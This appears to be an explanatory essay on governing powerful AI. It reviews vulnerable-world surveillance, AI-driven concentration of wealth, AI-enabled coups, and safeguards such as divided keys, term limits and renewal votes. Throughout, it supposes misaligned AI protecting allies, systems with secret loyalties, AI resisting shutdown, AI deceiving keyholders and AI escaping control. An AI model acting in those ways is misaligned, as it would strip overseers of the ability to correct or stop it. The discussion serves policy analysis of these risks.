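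Bostrom argues that to guard against all such inventions, states would need extremely effective policing, and a global authority would have to make every state take part. He imagines everyone wearing a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI would interpret the recordings and pass anything suspicious to human officers, who could send police or a drone. At $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of the world's income.

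The system would also make mistakes. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. If the AI wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each day, officers looking for those 8,000 would receive 800,000 false alarms daily. They would then rely on AI to decide which alarms mattered, so a misaligned system could protect its allies. The officers' superiors could also use the tags to find every opponent.

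Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He says the case for such surveillance is only about as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and acknowledges that the surveillance could help despots and leave the world with a single point of failure. Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance. The hypothesis seems a better argument for watching a few dangerous materials and machines than for watching everyone, at least until someone discovers a danger that targeted controls cannot contain.

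In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) propose standards that could guide a good world authority, under four headings: efficiency, allocation, population and process. They ask how the prospect of superintelligence should shift people's priorities, whatever their starting point, rather than choosing one political ideology. For example, someone who cares little about equality today might have reason to care more about it, or about different kinds of inequality, once machines can do almost all work.

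Efficiency, as they use the word, includes avoiding disaster as well as waste. Policy should put unusual weight on making AI safe, preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation and reducing turbulence. It should also let people reach the enormous benefits of superintelligence, preferably soon enough for people alive today to share them. An institution that stopped all progress to protect its goal would fail that last standard.

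Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that preventing failures of cooperation could involve favouring a path that gives some actor a decisive advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world in an emergency. But an actor strong enough to stop everyone else from causing a catastrophe could also seize power. Standards for what it should do are therefore not enough without some way to restrain the people in charge of it.

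### How AI wealth could undo democracy

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho worries more about AI's owners than about AI escaping their control. In his worst case, which he does not present as a forecast, the American government tries to keep ahead of China by exempting AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, and by giving them money and protection. With cheaper capital than other firms, the AI companies buy up their suppliers and customers. Businesses that have replaced their staff with AI cannot easily go back, so the AI companies can raise prices and take most of the profits.

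These companies could then threaten to cut off AI to a business or a whole country, which Carvalho compares to a national strike. Governments would be in a weak position to resist. As people lost their jobs, income tax revenue would fall just as more people needed support, and governments would have to bargain with the AI companies for the money.

The concentration might be much weaker if powerful AI became cheap to build. Carvalho took this possibility seriously, writing soon after DeepSeek released a strong model reportedly trained for far less than its American rivals. But he argues that even cheap AI would end the dependence of the rich on the poor. A medieval lord needed peasants to grow his food and a steward to run his estate. A family that owns a car factory today could one day use it to make robots that farm its land and serve its household. The family would hire nobody and sell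 nothing, so there would be no wages or sales to tax.

This last step is less certain than he suggests. Governments taxed land long before they taxed incomes, and they could tax a robot factory even if it never sold a robot. But they would need enough power to collect it from people who controlled most of the economy. There is already some evidence that AI can help rulers deal with opposition. Carvalho cites research finding that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later unrest.

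### Seizing power without soldiers or officials

A coup would be faster than the process Carvalho describes, which could take years and break few laws. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as head of government. Workers went on strike, many civil servants ignored his orders, and the central bank refused him money. Kapp could not run the country, and he fled after four days.

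Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. The report notes that even dictators now rely on other people to fight and govern for them. If AI systems did that work, the leader of a coup like Kapp's would not need the consent of soldiers, clerks or bankers.

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the report, lists heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the most likely plotters. They could make the AI workforce loyal only to themselves, secretly build that loyalty into systems that other people use, or keep the most dangerous abilities for a small group. *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025), an interview with Davidson, discusses three routes to power. Plotters could turn an existing army against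 the government, a private group could build an automated force of its own, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on their office.

The danger begins before AI is better than people at everything. Davidson and colleagues focus on systems that surpass the best experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. A would-be ruler would still need enough robots or obedient people to hold buildings and move supplies, so the physical work of government may remain an obstacle for longer than the mental work. None of this has happened yet, and the argument is based on how coups work today and what AI might change.

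A contributor to a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human coup would make an AI takeover easier. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems with enormous power, and could hardly ask other people to check those systems without revealing the plot. Measures that prevent coups may therefore also protect people against misaligned AI.

### Designs for restraining both rulers and AI

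Some constitutional designs reduce one danger but increase the other. The judgements in the table come from reasoning and from experience with human governments, since nobody has tried these designs on very powerful AI.

| Design | Seizure of power by people | Loss of control to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Divided keys | Less likely | More likely if many people must agree to stop a system |
| Term limits | Less likely, if rulers obey them | Somewhat more likely, because overseers are less experienced |
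| Renewal votes | Less likely | Less likely, until people can't manage without the system |
| AI bound to law over orders | Less likely, unless plotters control the law | More likely if the AI may resist being switched off |
| Several centres of power | Less likely | More likely if the centres race |

With divided keys, several people must agree before an AI system can act. The body that manages the internet's domain names protects its master key this way. It assigns seven volunteers to each of two sites, and at least three must attend before anyone can use the key. In February 2020, a ceremony for using the key had to be postponed for a few days because a safe would not open. A delay like that could be disastrous if people were trying to stop an AI system.

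The solution is to require more keys to give a system new powers than to stop it. For example, nine keyholders might each have a 10 percent chance of being willing to join a coup and a 30 percent chance of failing to act in an emergency. If these chances are independent and any action takes five keys, there is about a 0.1 percent chance that enough of them would join a coup, but a 10 percent chance that too few would act to stop a dangerous system. If two keys are enough to stop it, the chance of failing to stop it falls below 0.1 percent. But there would be a 23 percent chance that at least two keyholders were willing to join a coup, and they could threaten to shut down a system that hospitals and power stations relied on. All these figures would also be far too optimistic if an AI could persuade or deceive all nine keyholders.

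Term limits keep one person from building a private following among the staff, but only if someone can enforce them. China's legislature removed the limit on its president's terms in 2018 by 2,958 votes to 2. Limits also shift power to those who stay. In a 2002 survey of legislators in all fifty American states, John Carey and colleagues found that term limits increased the influence of governors and the bureaucracy over legislatures. If the permanent bureaucracy consisted of AI systems, inexperienced overseers might defer to them.

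The length of a term also matters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. At ten times the usual pace, a four-year term would contain forty years of change, and decisions like those made over the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would have to be made in 31 hours. Shorter terms would let voters respond sooner but leave overseers even less time to learn the job.

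Renewal votes on the AI system itself could avoid some of this. Its authority would end on a fixed date unless an assembly extended it. The main danger is that renewal becomes routine. When 16 surveillance powers in the American Patriot Act were due to expire, Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The other two lapsed only in 2020. Refusing to renew an AI system that ran the banks and the electricity supply would be even harder, so people would need a working substitute before each vote.

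The assembly might be harder to capture if some legislators were chosen at random, as Carvalho proposes and as ancient Athens chose many officials. Venice used alternating lots and votes to choose its head of state from 1268 until the republic fell, partly to stop families from fixing the result. Carvalho accepts that ordinary citizens would know less than professional politicians, but thinks expertise will matter less once AI can provide it. Randomly chosen legislators would therefore be a better defence against a human elite than against AI, because they would have to rely on AI for advice about whether to renew the AI's powers.

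Developers could also train AI systems to obey the law over any order from a president, general or company director. Plotters would then face the kind of refusal that defeated Kapp, and AI systems might refuse more dependably than frightened officials. This safeguard would fail if the plotters could rewrite the law first, as Hitler's government could after parliament passed an act in 1933 allowing it to make laws alone. It would also fail if someone had secretly trained the systems to make exceptions, which is why Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing them for hidden loyalties.

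A system that can refuse orders as unlawful may also refuse to be corrected. Letting it decline unlawful tasks but never resist a pause or shutdown could limit this danger. A coup leader could then switch off the systems that refused and look for others that would obey, so this rule works only if no single person controls a replacement. Courts would also have to decide what the law meant. If judges left that to the AI because it understood the law better than they did, it would gain control of the rules that bound it.

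Several independent centres of power would make it harder for any one group to find obedient replacements. Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several providers, and want AI projects to share access to their best models. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. Carvalho wants other democracies to build their own AI so that they do not depend entirely on the United States, and would use competition law to limit how much of the economy a few people control.

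But each additional centre is another place where people could lose control of AI. If each had an independent 2 percent chance of a disaster that ended human control everywhere, the total risk would be about 10 percent with five centres and 18 percent with ten. Competition might also make each centre less careful. However, systems at one centre might help contain an AI that had escaped from another. This seems reasonably likely if AI is about as capable as people, which is a reason to prefer several centres. If AI is far more capable, one escape might permanently end human control, and a single well-guarded project could be safer, provided people had some way to restrain its leaders.

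Combining these arrangements could cover some of their weaknesses. Several countries might run a single project, with keys held in each country, systems trained to refuse unlawful orders, and authority that expired unless their legislatures renewed it. That would avoid a race without giving one government sole command. It would still fail if the countries' leaders conspired, or if the AI were misaligned and capable enough to get around all of these safeguards.

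### The case for accepting impermanence

In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that no generation had the right to bind the next, and calculated from mortality tables that every constitution should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that a government with a fixed end date would invite a dangerous struggle each time the date approached. A permanent arrangement for controlling AI would impose its founders' mistakes on everyone who came later, but if arrangements expired, plotters and AI systems might exploit each gap between one and the next.

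The American constitution shows how serious founders' mistakes can be. It barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and forbade amending that clause until then. Because the protection expired, Congress could ban the trade from January 1, 1808. If the founders had made the clause permanent and left AI staff to enforce it, later generations might never have been able to remove it. Carvalho opens with Edmund Burke's remark that a state "without the means of some change is without the means of its conservation".

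People could therefore aim for an arrangement that lasts a few decades and leaves its successors able to do better. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution need not be perfectly stable from the start, because it can learn to protect itself better over time. Aiming for a few decades also lets people start before anyone knows which values deserve protection. The yearly risk of losing control would still have to fall with each new arrangement.

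Voters can replace a bad law or leader, but people who had handed power to a far stronger AI might never get it back. The strongest protection should therefore go to a few rules that let people correct mistakes later, such as those that require regular elections, preserve the power to stop AI systems, and ban giving any person or system authority that nobody can withdraw. Future citizens would still have to interpret these rules, including who may vote and what counts as stopping a system. And if a majority wanted to give up control permanently, the institution would have to either overrule them or let them do it.
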